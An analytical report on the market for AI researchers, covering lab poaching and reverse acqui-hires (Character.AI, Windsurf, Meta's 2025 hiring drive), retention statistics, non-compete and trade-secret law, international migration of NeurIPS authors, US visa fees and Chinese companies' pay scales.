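The first approach may come from an executive rather than a recruiter. Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, announced in June 2026 that he was joining OpenAI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he had wanted to work with Shazeer since the company began and that it "only took 10 years" (Quartz, 2026).

Much of a large offer usually consists of shares that vest, meaning the employee comes to own them in stages, commonly over four years. A researcher who receives $8 million in shares on joining a lab and leaves after one year keeps a quarter of them and gives up $6 million. If the share price has tripled by then, the loss is $18 million, and a rival has to make up for it before the researcher gains financially by moving. Vesting therefore best protects a lab from losing researchers while its share price is rising.

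According to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, researchers also move for computing power, influence over what gets built and the freedom to pursue their own technical approach. Some expect AI to automate more of their work and want to sell their expertise while it still commands a premium.

The current employer can make a counteroffer. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI offered some staff retention bonuses of more than $2 million, plus $20 million or more in additional equity. OpenAI wanted to stop them from joining Safe Superintelligence, the start-up of OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever.

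Sometimes a whole team leaves. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, hired about 20 people from OpenAI before she announced her own start-up, Thinking Machines Lab, in February 2025. A team that already works well together can start faster than the same number of strangers, and its old employer loses both the people and their working relationships at once.

In a reverse acqui-hire, the hiring company also pays the start-up that its recruits leave. In July 2025 Google agreed to pay about $2.4 billion to license the technology of Windsurf, a coding start-up, and hire its chief executive, a co-founder and a small group of staff, according to unnamed people quoted in Bloomberg's *Google Is Said to Pay $2.4 Billion for Windsurf Assets, Talent* (2025). Google confirmed the hires and said it had taken no stake, but declined to comment on the price. OpenAI had been about to buy all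 of Windsurf, but that deal fell through, partly because Microsoft would have gained access to Windsurf's technology, as *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding* explains. Three days after Google's deal, Cognition, another start-up, bought what was left of Windsurf.

### Google, Character.AI and Noam Shazeer

Shazeer joined Google in 2000. By 2021 he and a colleague, Daniel De Freitas, had built a chatbot that Google would not release, so they left and founded Character.AI, which let people talk to invented characters. Investors later valued it at $1 billion.

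On 2 August 2024 Character.AI announced that it had licensed its language model technology to Google and that both its founders would return there. The licence was non-exclusive, so Character.AI could also license the technology to others (Cai, 2024, *Google hires top talent from startup Character.AI, signs licensing deal*). About 30 of its roughly 130 employees went with the founders to work on Gemini, Google's main AI model, according to *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders*. Investors received $88 a share, about two and a half times the price at the last funding round. Character.AI's top lawyer became interim chief executive.

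Character.AI carried on as a separate business, but it stopped building its own models and used open ones such as Meta's Llama. Its investors had done well, but one fewer company was training its own language models. Mascarenhas, Huang and Pau reported in *Character.AI in Talks to Sell or Raise Money* that, a year later, its executives were discussing a sale. They were also talking to investors about raising several hundred million dollars, which would have valued the company at over $1 billion.

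Shazeer became one of Gemini's leaders. On 17 June 2026, less than two years after the deal, he announced that he was leaving for OpenAI, where he now heads research on model architecture. 虎嗅网's *谷歌Transformer之父跳槽OpenAI，沙泽尔究竟在想什么？* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese business site, attributes his departure to Google's bureaucracy. According to the article, new conversational products needed approval from several departments, which could take months, whereas OpenAI releases products quickly. This is a journalist's interpretation, and Shazeer gave no reason in his announcement.

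Reuters' *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI* (2026) puts the cost of the 2024 deal at a "reported" $2.7 billion. That is about $84 million for each of the 32 people, but the money also bought the licence and paid off the investors, so the figure doesn't show what anyone earned. Gemini caught up with ChatGPT on several tests while Shazeer was at Google, and Google keeps whatever he and the others built, so his departure doesn't prove that Google wasted the money.

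### Meta's recruiting drive of 2025

Meta's Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, were a serious disappointment, and Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, then rebuilt the company's AI organisation. According to *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026), Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, which prepares training data, mainly to hire its founder, Alexandr Wang, and the best people from its evaluation and safety lab. Wang took charge of a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs. In late June, Meta hired four researchers from OpenAI on a single day (Gurman and Wagner, 2025, *Meta taps four OpenAI researchers for Superintelligence team*).

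Kan and colleagues describe pay packages of several hundred million dollars, and sometimes more than $1 billion. The best-known was Meta's offer to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines. The Wall Street Journal reported that it could have been worth up to $1.5 billion, but only with the highest bonuses and an exceptional rise in Meta's share price. Tulloch turned it down and joined Meta a few months later on terms that neither side has disclosed, according to 凤凰网's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Journal's reporting.

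Some of the people involved dispute the numbers. Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Lucas Beyer, who moved from OpenAI to Meta that month, publicly denied receiving one, and a Meta spokesman called the Journal's account of the Tulloch offer inaccurate. Altman had reason to make Meta's recruits look as if they had gone for the money, and Meta had reason to play down the figures because its existing engineers might ask for the same. Beyer denied only a signing bonus, which doesn't rule out a very large grant of shares that vests over several years.

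The new group began losing people almost at once. A Meta spokesman confirmed that Ethan Knight had left the group's small core team within weeks of joining (The Decoder, 2025). Avi Verma and Rishabh Agarwal left the wider organisation, and some recruits from OpenAI went back there. Long-serving staff left too. The National CIO Review's *Turnover Hits Meta’s New AI Division as Early Hires Exit* names Bert Maher, who had spent 12 years at Meta and helped build PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for training neural networks, before he went to Anthropic. Large offers to newcomers can push out colleagues who earn much less for similar work, though Maher may have had other reasons. Meta split the new group into four less than two months after forming it.

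Meta needed to catch up, and its hiring drive may have been worth the money even if some of its stars stayed for only a year. It launched a new family of models, Muse, in September 2026, and had released competitive models and a very cheap coding agent in the months before. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Tulloch put off leaving until the Muse launch and told colleagues the next day. Nobody outside Meta can say how much of the improvement in its models came from the new researchers and how much from the extra computing power it bought at the same time.

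### The departures of 2026

Google DeepMind lost two of its best-known researchers in June 2026, when Shazeer went to OpenAI and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting the shapes of proteins, went to Anthropic. In August Demis Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) linked the change to pressure from rivals, the loss of several top researchers and a months-long delay to Gemini 3.5 Pro. The delay may have been both a cause and a result of departures.

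Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left the same week after 27 years at the company, along with three long-standing colleagues, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. Their new company, Discovery Loop, aims to automate the cycle of forming hypotheses, running experiments and analysing results. Google reportedly tried to keep them, then became a founding investor and agreed to supply computing power, according to 凤凰网's *只失业了一秒钟！离开谷歌后，“AI教父”创业了* (2026). Google will still benefit from their work if the company succeeds, which it wouldn't if they had joined OpenAI. Alphabet's shares fell 4% on the day of the news, but investors were also reacting to Hassabis's change of job.

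Thinking Machines, which began by hiring from OpenAI, has lost four of its co-founders.

| Co-founder | First move after Thinking Machines | Next move |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Tulloch | Meta, 2025 | Announced departure in September 2026, destination unknown |
| Barret Zoph | OpenAI | Google, August 2026 |
| Luke Metz | OpenAI | Meta, August 2026 |
| Lilian Weng | OpenAI, reported in July 2026 | |

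Weng said that being a co-founder had affected her health and that she wanted a more focused role. The Information then reported that she was returning to OpenAI to work on AI systems that help build their successors. Tulloch had spent 11 years at Meta before joining OpenAI in 2023, and by 2026 he had worked at three companies and returned to Meta.

### Do most people stay?

Famous researchers are not representative of other staff. Nolan summarises the most widely quoted figures for ordinary staff, which come from a 2025 report by SignalFire, a venture capital firm. Anthropic had kept 80% of the employees it hired in the previous two years, Google DeepMind 78%, OpenAI 67% and Meta 64%. Engineers were eight times more likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic than the other way, and almost eleven times more likely to move from DeepMind to Anthropic than the other way.

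SignalFire invests in start-ups, so it has less reason than a statistics office to define its measures carefully, and the definition of retention affects this comparison. If the retention rate is the share of all recent hires who are still at the company, it favours companies that hired most recently. Suppose that two companies each lose 20% of their recruits a year. If one hired everybody a year ago and the other hired everybody two years ago, the first still has 80% of them and the second has 64%. That is the same gap as between Anthropic and Meta, even though people in the example are equally likely to leave either company. Real hiring is more spread out, so this effect probably explains only part of the difference.

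The flow ratios have a similar problem if they compare numbers of people. If a company with 2,000 engineers and a rival with 500 each lose 2% of them to the other, 40 people move one way and ten the other. The ratio is four to one, even though engineers at both companies are equally likely to move. Anthropic was smaller and growing faster, so a ratio well above one is unsurprising. Eight or eleven to one is large enough that many engineers probably did prefer Anthropic. But the figures predate Meta's hiring drive and cover engineers in general rather than researchers.

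In a much larger study from October 2026, *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, Li, Zheng and colleagues used about 535 million employment records to follow people who left AI jobs for another company between 2010 and 2022. They counted a job as AI work if its title or description contained any of 213 terms. The 10% of companies that hired the most of these workers took 56% of them in 2010 and 73% in 2022.

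That is still less concentrated than in other kinds of work, where the top tenth took about 83% throughout. Part of the rise may also be arithmetic, because when few people move, most companies that hire anyone hire only one or two, which limits the share the top tenth can have.

The researchers also tested whether past hiring attracts more hiring. In their model, a company's chance of getting the next recruit is proportional to

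(number of past recruits)^α

The exponent α describes how a company's new recruits rise with its past ones. If α is one, a company with twice as many past recruits attracts twice as many new ones. For AI workers, α was 1.046 in the United States and 1.239 in south-east Asia, so a company with twice the past recruits attracted 2.07 and 2.36 times as many new ones, respectively. For other work, α was slightly below one everywhere. American companies with more past AI recruits therefore had only a small extra advantage in attracting new ones. Li and colleagues also ranked companies by how many people they attracted from companies that were themselves attractive. Of the American companies in the top tenth for AI work, 73% were still there a year later, compared with 91% for other work.

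These results are weak evidence about today's frontier labs. The study covers only publicly traded companies, so it leaves out universities, start-ups, and OpenAI and Anthropic, which were private throughout the period. Its leading American employers include JPMorgan Chase and Walmart. The data end in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, because records of later moves are less complete. The study does show that AI workers' favourite employers changed quickly even before the present competition, so it is risky to assume that the companies attracting the most researchers this year will still do so in three years.

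### What the law allows

A non-compete clause bars a departing employee from working for a rival for a period. British courts enforce such clauses if they go no further than is reasonable to protect the employer's business. California makes them void for nearly all employees, so labs there can't use them to keep staff. Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, reportedly enforces clauses of six to 12 months on some of its AI researchers and pays them their normal salaries during that time, according to Nolan. In a field where a model can be out of date within months, a year away sets a researcher back much more than the salary makes up for. Neither company gets any research from that person in the meantime.

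Trade-secret law lets people change jobs but forbids them to take confidential information with them. More than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI, and Apple is suing the company. According to Axios, Apple alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information out of people it was considering hiring, before any of them had moved.

In AI research, a company's secrets are hard to distinguish from a researcher's skills. A researcher who takes no files can still remember that a promising method failed at large scale. That knowledge could save the new employer millions of dollars in computing, and the old employer would find it very hard to prove that anyone had used it.

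Reverse acqui-hires raise a different legal issue, because competition authorities can review and block a merger, but hiring a company's staff and licensing its technology may not count as one. Google's deal with Character.AI followed Microsoft's $650 million deal with the start-up Inflection in March 2024 and Amazon's hiring of the founders of Adept that June. Authorities in the United States and Europe were soon scrutinising such arrangements, according to Tech Monitor. In September 2024 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that the Inflection deal counted as a merger, then cleared it. Companies therefore can't rely on the form of a deal to avoid review, but the staff may have been working for their new employer for months before a review ends.

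### Does hiring from rivals only move people around?

When OpenAI hires a researcher from Google, the total number of researchers doesn't immediately change. Google may fill the vacancy from Meta, and Meta may fill its own from a university. The chain ends when an employer leaves a post empty or hires someone new to the field. If nobody would otherwise have hired that newcomer, the original move has led to an additional researcher. If able newcomers are scarce, the employer that pays least will usually be left with the empty post.

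Competition between labs can also raise pay without producing any more research. Suppose a researcher's work is worth $10 million a year to Google and $8 million to OpenAI. If each lab considers only its own output, Google can keep the researcher for slightly more than $8 million. Now suppose that each lab also gains 50 cents for every dollar of output its rival loses. OpenAI will then pay up to

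8 + 0.5 × 10 = $13 million

and Google will pay up to

10 + 0.5 × 8 = $14 million.

The researcher stays at Google and does the same work, but Google has to pay more than $13 million. If only OpenAI counts its rival's losses when it bids, it offers $13 million against Google's $10 million, and the researcher moves to OpenAI, where the work is worth less. Very large offers are therefore weak evidence of how much a person adds to research.

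Other moves do improve the match between researcher and employer. If 虎嗅网 is right about Shazeer, a researcher who wants to get ideas to users quickly will get more done at OpenAI than at Google. Weng may do better work without a company to run. But Axios notes that research depends on trust and long-lasting teams, so a departure can delay a project and unsettle those who remain. Frequent moves also give labs less reason to train newcomers, since a rival may hire them as soon as they become useful.

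People who move also bring know-how, which spares the new employer from repeating old mistakes. Economists call this learning by hiring. Li and colleagues found that companies whose position in the network of AI moves improved sharply were later worth about 10% more than similar companies whose position hadn't. The hiring may not have caused this gain, since investors may have noticed the same good prospects that attracted the staff. Even if it did, the gain was measured relative to other companies, so the companies that gained value may have merely taken it from the others. To show that the spread of know-how helps the whole field, a study would have to measure the research output of both the companies that gained people and those that lost them.

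Safety know-how can spread in the same way. Jan Leike, who criticised OpenAI's priorities when he left for Anthropic in 2024, took years of experience in alignment research with him. But hiring also spreads methods for building stronger models, which anyone who thinks AI is advancing too fast will see as a drawback.

Higher pay should attract newcomers in the long run, although students choosing a career probably care more about what an ordinary researcher earns than about a few enormous offers. But as long as funded doctoral places are scarce, higher salaries will mostly attract people who already have most of the skills, such as physicists and programmers. They can become useful within months, and a lab that hires one adds a researcher to the field instead of taking one from a rival.

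## How much depends on migration between countries?

A country can gain researchers, as a lab can, by attracting people trained elsewhere. The United States has done this for decades. About two-thirds of the AI researchers who work there and publish at a leading conference earned their first degree abroad. Many came from China, which now educates more of the world's AI researchers than any other country, and a growing share of them stay there.

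### Where conference authors study and work

The largest recent count is the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026. It covers people with papers at NeurIPS 2025, which accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang used AI tools to trace more than 10,000 of those authors. They treated the country of a person's first degree as the country of origin, a rough stand-in for nationality.

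By this definition, 57% of the authors came from China and 13% from the United States. China has also overtaken the United States as a place to work.

| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 46% | 57% |
| Working in China | 27% | 41% |
| Working in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| Chinese-origin authors who work in China | 57% | 69% |

The two-thirds figure follows from these results. The United States kept 89% of its graduates, so about 12% of all authors had an American first degree and worked in the country. But 34% of all authors worked there, so the other 22% must have taken their first degrees elsewhere. Chinese graduates are the largest group of these. They made up 38% of top AI researchers at American organisations in 2022, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. Carnegie found that their share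 had since risen by four percentage points.

A larger share of Chinese graduates now stay in China, but the number working abroad has probably risen too. In 2022, 46% of NeurIPS authors were Chinese graduates and 43% of those worked outside China, which made them about 20% of all authors. In 2025 the figures were 57% and 31%, or about 18% of all authors. Because the conference grew in between, this smaller share probably represents more people.

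Carnegie also reports a net gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States in 2025 and a net loss of 1,729 for China. These figures roughly match the difference between the number of sampled authors who work in each country and the number who took a first degree there, so they reflect moves made over whole careers rather than in 2025 alone.

Most Chinese researchers who have settled in the United States have stayed. Carnegie Endowment (2025) went back to a sample of NeurIPS 2019 authors and followed the 100 Chinese researchers in it who were then at American institutions. By 2025, 87 were still in the country, ten had returned to China and three had gone elsewhere, KrASIA reported. That is a loss of about 2% a year, over a period that included a pandemic and growing hostility between the two governments.

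Many Chinese researchers in the United States say they have trouble getting visas and are afraid to travel in case officials won't let them back in, according to The New York Times' *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025). One of them, Yao Shunyu, stayed in the country but left Anthropic for Google, partly because Anthropic's executives had publicly called China a security threat.

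### Labs that publish little

Google had the most conference authors of any institution in 2022, and Peking University had the most in 2025. Google may have fallen behind partly because it publishes less. This count misses anyone whose employer keeps their work secret, and researchers who move to big companies publish far fewer papers than before.

Suppose two countries have 1,000 researchers each, and half of the researchers at universities and open labs have a paper at the conference in a given year. In the first country, all 1,000 work at universities and open labs, so 500 appear in the count. In the second, 500 work there and the other 500 work at secretive labs, where only one in ten has a paper, so 300 appear. The first country seems to have 63% of the researchers, although both have the same number.

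Counting only researchers who publish probably makes the United States look weaker than it is, since OpenAI and Anthropic are both there and neither publishes the details of how it builds its best models. The 69% is probably too high for the same reason, because a Chinese graduate who joins an American lab and stops publishing drops out of the sample, while a classmate who becomes a professor in Beijing stays in it. Chinese labs have released more about their models. DeepSeek's five main technical papers listed 223 authors, so Stanford HAI's *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base* (2025) could examine each author's career.

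Secrecy probably does not explain the whole shift. The Economist counted the same conference separately and found that half of the presenting researchers had begun their careers in China, up from 29% in 2019, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* notes that counting citations instead of conference papers tends to give China an even larger share. China also added more than 2,000 undergraduate AI programmes between 2018 and 2024, according to WRAL TechWire's *In One Key Artificial Intelligence Metric, China Pulls Ahead of the U.S*, though their quality presumably varies.

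### From a foreign university to an American company

Most foreign researchers who join American labs do a doctorate in the United States first. *Mapping the Institutional Pipeline for Global AI Talent* (Fry and Glennon, 2025) examines the careers of 1,757 people who finished AI doctorates at twenty leading American universities between 2014 and 2018. Just over half had taken their first degree abroad. About 30% came from low- and middle-income countries in Asia, nearly all of them from China or India.

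The study divides the route into three stages, beginning with the match between student and advisor. An admissions committee in Illinois may not know what a grade from a provincial Chinese university means, but a professor who studied there does. After controlling for university, department, graduation year and earlier publications, students from the Asian group were 13 percentage points more likely than Americans to have an advisor who had also studied in that region. Of the foreign students who answered a survey, 60% knew their advisor before starting, compared with 45% of the Americans.

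Doctoral students from the Asian group were 22 percentage points more likely than Americans to intern at a company. Advisors who had written papers with company researchers especially helped these students, who had fewer American contacts of their own. Advisors' connections mattered less in top computer science departments, where companies recruit directly.

The last stage is the first job.

| | American first degree | Mostly China and India | Other countries |
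|---|---|---|---|
| Papers before finishing the doctorate | 4.4 | 8.3 | 5.8 |
| Advisor directly arranged an internship (survey) | 5% | 27% | 13% |
| First job in industry | 51% | 70% | 58% |
| First job at a top AI employer | 26% | 51% | 38% |

Of those in the Asian group who reached a top employer, 61% had done an internship first, compared with half of everyone else. Fry and Glennon suggest that an internship lets a company see the work of someone whose earlier education it can't easily judge. But these students were also more interested in industry before they started and published nearly twice as many papers as the Americans, so some would have reached the same companies without an internship or a well-connected advisor.

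The survey evidence is thin, because only 14% of the students and 10% of the advisors replied. The list of "top AI employers" includes Google, Facebook and Microsoft, but also Disney and Wells Fargo, and it omits OpenAI and Anthropic. Still, the same route evidently leads to frontier labs. Ji Lin took a first degree in China, did a doctorate at MIT under the Chinese-born professor Song Han, and later worked at Nvidia and OpenAI. Meta hired 11 leading scientists when it set up its superintelligence group. All were immigrants, and most had American doctorates.

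This also increases the harm done when labs hire professors away from universities. If a lab hires a Chinese-born professor, some students in China may lose the only person in the department who would have recognised them as exceptional.

### Visas and the new fees

The doctorate is also the easiest legal way to move to the United States. The F-1 student visa has no yearly limit. After graduating, students can work for 12 months under Optional Practical Training (OPT), and those with science and engineering degrees can extend this by 24 months. To stay longer, most need an employer to get them an H-1B visa for skilled workers. The government issues 85,000 a year, including 20,000 reserved for people with advanced American degrees, and holds a lottery when demand is higher. Universities and research nonprofits are exempt from the limit. Researchers with an outstanding record can instead apply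 for an O-1 visa, which has no lottery.

OPT matters so much because it gives people several chances. In the lottery for fiscal year 2022, about 42% of applications succeeded. Someone who can enter three times at those odds has a

1 − 0.58³ = 80%

chance of getting a visa, compared with 42% for someone who can enter only once. It also pushes people towards companies. A postdoc who spends the OPT years at a university has fewer chances left if they want to move to a lab later. As one student told Fry and Glennon, "if you use up your OPT, you're then screwed".

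In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, for which employers had typically paid between $2,000 and $5,000. The fee doesn't apply to people already in the country on student visas (Raymond, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*). A lab could still hire a new Stanford graduate from India at the old price, but had to pay $100,000 to bring the same person from Bangalore. In June 2026 a federal judge struck the fee down as a tax that Congress had never authorised, and in July an appeals court refused to suspend that ruling. The administration extended the fee for another year in September, but the court order still blocks enforcement.

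The administration's own figures show a large effect on H-1B applications in general. Legal 500's *Business Immigration Monthly* (2026) lists them:

- Applications for new H-1B visas at American consulates fell by 97%.
- Lottery entries from large IT outsourcing companies fell from 24,946 to 2,055.
- The share of entries for people with advanced American degrees rose from 45% to 66%.
- Employers paid the fee for just over 700 approved petitions.

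None of these figures separates AI researchers from other skilled workers. They suggest that the fee mainly drove away outsourcing companies and made employers prefer foreigners who had studied in the United States. A frontier lab could easily afford the fee, since $100,000 is less than six months' pay for one of OpenAI's residents. Start-ups and universities are less able to pay, and there is no general exemption for universities that hire from abroad.

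Two newer proposals would apply to students whom the first fee did not cover. In August, the Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposed charging $103,265 for every H-1B petition subject to the yearly limit, including those for people with advanced American degrees. In October, the department's *Optional Practical Training Fees* (2026) proposed charging $70,000 for a student's initial OPT and $30,000 for any subsequent OPT. The new fees for a foreign graduate who worked for three years under OPT and then got an H-1B visa would total $203,265.

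The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) wants to stop fraud, such as "pay-to-stay" schemes in which students effectively buy permission to stay, and to protect American workers from cheap competition. It expects the fees to make universities more careful about which students they recommend for OPT, according to Newsroom America's *DHS Proposes $70,000 Fee for Foreign Student Work Program* (2026). The Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours skilled immigration, argues in *DHS's $100k Fee on STEM OPT Would Break High-Skilled Immigration* (2026) that the fee would devastate America's most important source of foreign talent.

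For frontier labs, the direct cost would again be small compared with what they pay researchers. The greater danger to them is that fewer foreign students might start degrees in the US. *Trump Proposes $70K Fee for Foreign Student Work Program* (Alonso, 2026) reports that the administration expects universities to pay the OPT fee. A university that had to spend $70,000 so that a graduate could work for Google would have good reason to admit fewer foreign students, unless Google paid it back. Prospective students would also have to decide whether to begin a five-year degree without knowing if anyone would pay for them to stay afterwards.

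Past research supports this worry. Fry and Glennon cite studies which found that a longer OPT period drew more foreign students into eligible subjects and led more of them to work in the United States afterwards. One person they interviewed now advises students in India not to come unless they plan to return home. The Carnegie count can't yet show whether the recent changes have had the opposite effect, because researchers submitted their NeurIPS 2025 papers months before the first fee. Carnegie attributes China's higher retention to older visa restrictions and better jobs in China, but its figures can't separate their effects.

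### Britain, Canada and the European Union

Other rich countries are easier to enter but have fewer frontier labs. Britain's Global Talent visa lets researchers come without a job offer if a recognised body endorses them. Canada's Global Talent Stream aims to give skilled technology workers a permit within about two weeks, and most EU countries issue a Blue Card to graduates with a job offer that pays enough.

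Governments have also offered money. *Where Will Tomorrow's Web Geniuses Go*, by the consultancy BCG, lists a European programme of nearly $600 million for long-term "super grants" and new schemes in Britain and France to help researchers move. BCG points out that academic salaries vary much less between countries than company pay does, so even a modest change in American policy could persuade academics to go elsewhere. That seems right for professors and postdocs, but people with offers from labs are less likely to be persuaded. The European programme is worth less than a fifth of what Anthropic spent on staff in the first half of 2026.

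So far Europe has gained little. Carnegie found Europe slightly more attractive as a place to work than in 2022, but it keeps only 60% of its graduates. Oxford and ETH Zurich have dropped out of the list of leading institutions. South Korea keeps 77% of its graduates, and two universities in Singapore are now in the top twenty. India's share of authors has fallen by two percentage points.

India is becoming a more important source of workers for the wider AI workforce, which includes many people who never publish. *Talent In Talent Out*, an analysis of September 2025 data by the European think tank interface, found that the Indian-trained share was rising across the main destination countries while the Chinese-trained share was falling. An EU agreement with India on the movement of workers should add to this trend. Europe may therefore find it easier to recruit engineers than researchers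 who publish at NeurIPS.

American labs can also avoid US visa problems by hiring for their offices in Britain, where a researcher from Shanghai who can't get into the United States might do much the same work.

### How Chinese labs recruit at home

Chinese companies now give graduates much better reasons to stay in China. 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, based on interviews with researchers, recruiters and headhunters, describes roughly four levels of pay.

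| Group | Yearly package, including shares | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders of model research | Up to 100 million yuan (about $14 million) or more | A few at each company |
| Well-known specialists | Over 10 million yuan | 10 to 20 at each large company |
| Best new graduates | 5 million yuan or more | A few dozen at each company |
| Ordinary algorithm researchers | 2 to 3 million yuan | The largest group |

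ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent hire the graduates through special schemes, such as ByteDance's Top Seed. One doctoral candidate who joined ByteDance this year said a 6 million yuan package included share options and bonuses as well as cash. Some companies pay graduates a signing bonus of three months' salary if they start within a week of getting an offer, two months' if they start within two weeks, and nothing if they take more than three.

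Companies also pay students well before they graduate. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba offer doctoral interns in their most important research areas 5,000 to 6,000 yuan a day. Two years earlier, the average doctoral intern earned 10,000 yuan a month, which these interns now earn in two days. A manager told one master's student earning 5,000 yuan a day that a permanent job would pay 3 million yuan a year, and the student wanted to graduate at once. Internships at these rates are also a way for companies to recruit students before rivals do.

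Ties to universities can help some Chinese companies recruit. Two start-ups in Shanghai wanted the same doctoral student, who was about to accept an offer from one when the other, which had ties to a university, won by offering a teaching post there. At Zhipu, whose founders and senior managers mostly come from Tsinghua University, some students join hoping that the company's chief scientist, Tang Jie, will take them on for a degree.

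Companies recruit experienced staff from their rivals. In 2024, ByteDance reportedly paid tens of millions of yuan to hire Zhou Chang, who had led multimodal pre-training at Alibaba, and it soon made rapid progress on models that handle images and video. One large company listed a competitor's ten most important people and approached them all. It encouraged those who wouldn't join to start their own companies and offered to find them investors, because losing them that way would weaken the competitor just as much. During interviews, some candidates reveal how their current team works.

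ByteDance lost nearly 70 key technical staff from Seed, its model research group, in a single year. It responded with higher pay and a special class of shares for AI staff. It also keeps two teams of similar ability in its most important research areas, so that one can carry on if a rival hires the entire other team. This is sensible for ByteDance, but some scarce researchers spend their time duplicating a colleague's work.

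Chinese companies also recruit from American labs, and state programmes bring scientists home. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, spent eight months persuading Wu Yonghui, a research vice-president at Google DeepMind, to lead Seed. Headhunters tell OpenAI researchers that each of them is one of several hundred there but could run a whole operation in China.

A headhunter named York told the reporters that only about 200 people in the country could lead large-scale pre-training. York's estimate has no published list or definition behind it, and headhunters earn more when companies believe candidates are scarce. But a ByteDance recruiter independently recalled that the company's list of core researchers to approach in 2024 had a few hundred names.

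China had about 52,000 AI researchers in 2024, according to *China Narrows AI Talent Gap With U.S. as Research Enters Engineering Phase* (Zhang, 2025), so York's 200 would be about one in 260 of them. The number is so small partly because people learn the work by helping to run a training run on that scale. Only a few companies have enough chips for one, and each run needs only a few people in charge. If China doubled its output of doctorates, York's list might not grow unless more of those graduates got the chance to help with such a run.

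## Do the leading companies have the researchers they need?

Very few people have led a large training run, and labs compete hard for them. For most other research jobs, the leading companies seem able to hire about as many people as they want. Computing power often limits them more than staffing does, and AI systems now do a growing part of the work that junior researchers used to do. No lab publishes its unfilled posts by type of job, so most of the evidence is indirect.

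### Pay, growth and applicants

People usually cite high pay as evidence that labs are short of researchers. Anthropic's staff costs for the first half of 2026 were $3.2 billion, or about $600,000 for each of the 5,300 people it employed in September. That is $1.2 million a year, and the true average was higher because the company had fewer employees during those six months. Pay that keeps rising is consistent with a dynamic shortage, but rivals bidding for the same few people would also raise it.

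Employers outside the labs are paying more for AI skills too. *Pay and Beyond* (Castaneda, Bone and Stephany, 2026) examined about ten million American job advertisements from 2018 to 2025. Demand for AI skills rose sharply after late 2022 at firms of every size, and the extra pay for them rose most at small and medium-sized firms. Those firms' advertisements for AI jobs were also more likely than comparable ones to mention remote work and parental leave. The market for people who can use or adapt AI is evidently tight, but far more people can do that work than could do frontier research.

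The labs' growth is hard to reconcile with a general shortage. Anthropic recently grew from about 940 employees to 5,300 in 21 months, a rate of 2.7 times a year, adding more than 200 people a month on average. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that total staff at frontier labs grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. A company that couldn't find suitable people would struggle to grow this fast unless it lowered its standards, and outsiders can't check whether the labs have done that. The labs may still be taking people from other employers.

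Labs don't lack applicants either. One OpenAI recruiter reviews more than 1,000 a month for robotics alone. By itself, this is weak evidence that labs can find the researchers they need, since people can apply to many companies at once and many applicants may be unsuitable. Hume's test at Anthropic is better evidence because it identified able engineers with little experience on their résumés.

Nobody outside the labs knows how long their posts take to fill. OpenAI's 749 listings in August 2026 sound like a lot, but a company that is growing fast always has many openings. If hiring is steady,

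open posts = hires per month × months to fill each post

A company that hires 200 people a month and takes three and a half months to fill each post will have 700 open posts at any time. That delay doesn't necessarily mean candidates are scarce, because the hiring process alone can take ten weeks, as it can at Google DeepMind. A rise in the time it takes to fill the same kind of job would be better evidence of a shortage.

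Companies that sell shares to the public must warn investors about serious risks. Technology companies routinely include the risk of failing to attract skilled staff, so such a warning is weak evidence that any one company is short of them. A company's spending plans are more revealing. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's filing, lists ten main takeaways. One is that Anthropic has committed to roughly $800 billion of computing and will need more. (Fried's figure was $637 billion, and the two may count different contracts.) A lack of staff is not among the ten. Anthropic also had $131 billion on hand, so it could afford to hire many more people.

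According to Mowshowitz, the core of Anthropic's business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. The company told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it didn't manage this. The plan could be a response to a shortage of good researchers, but a company with plenty of them would have the same reason to want faster and cheaper research.

### Experience that people get only at a lab

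The better evidence of scarcity concerns a few kinds of experience. One headhunter roughly estimated that only 200 people in China could lead large-scale pre-training, and such a group grows slowly. If ten labs each started two very large training runs a year, and three people on each run made major decisions for the first time, 60 people a year would gain this experience, regardless of how many AI doctorates universities awarded.

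Anthropic struggled to find enough performance engineers in 2023, but candidates could show the skill at home on Hume's simulated chip. The shortage of people who can lead training runs costing hundreds of millions of dollars is different, because nobody can practise that at home.

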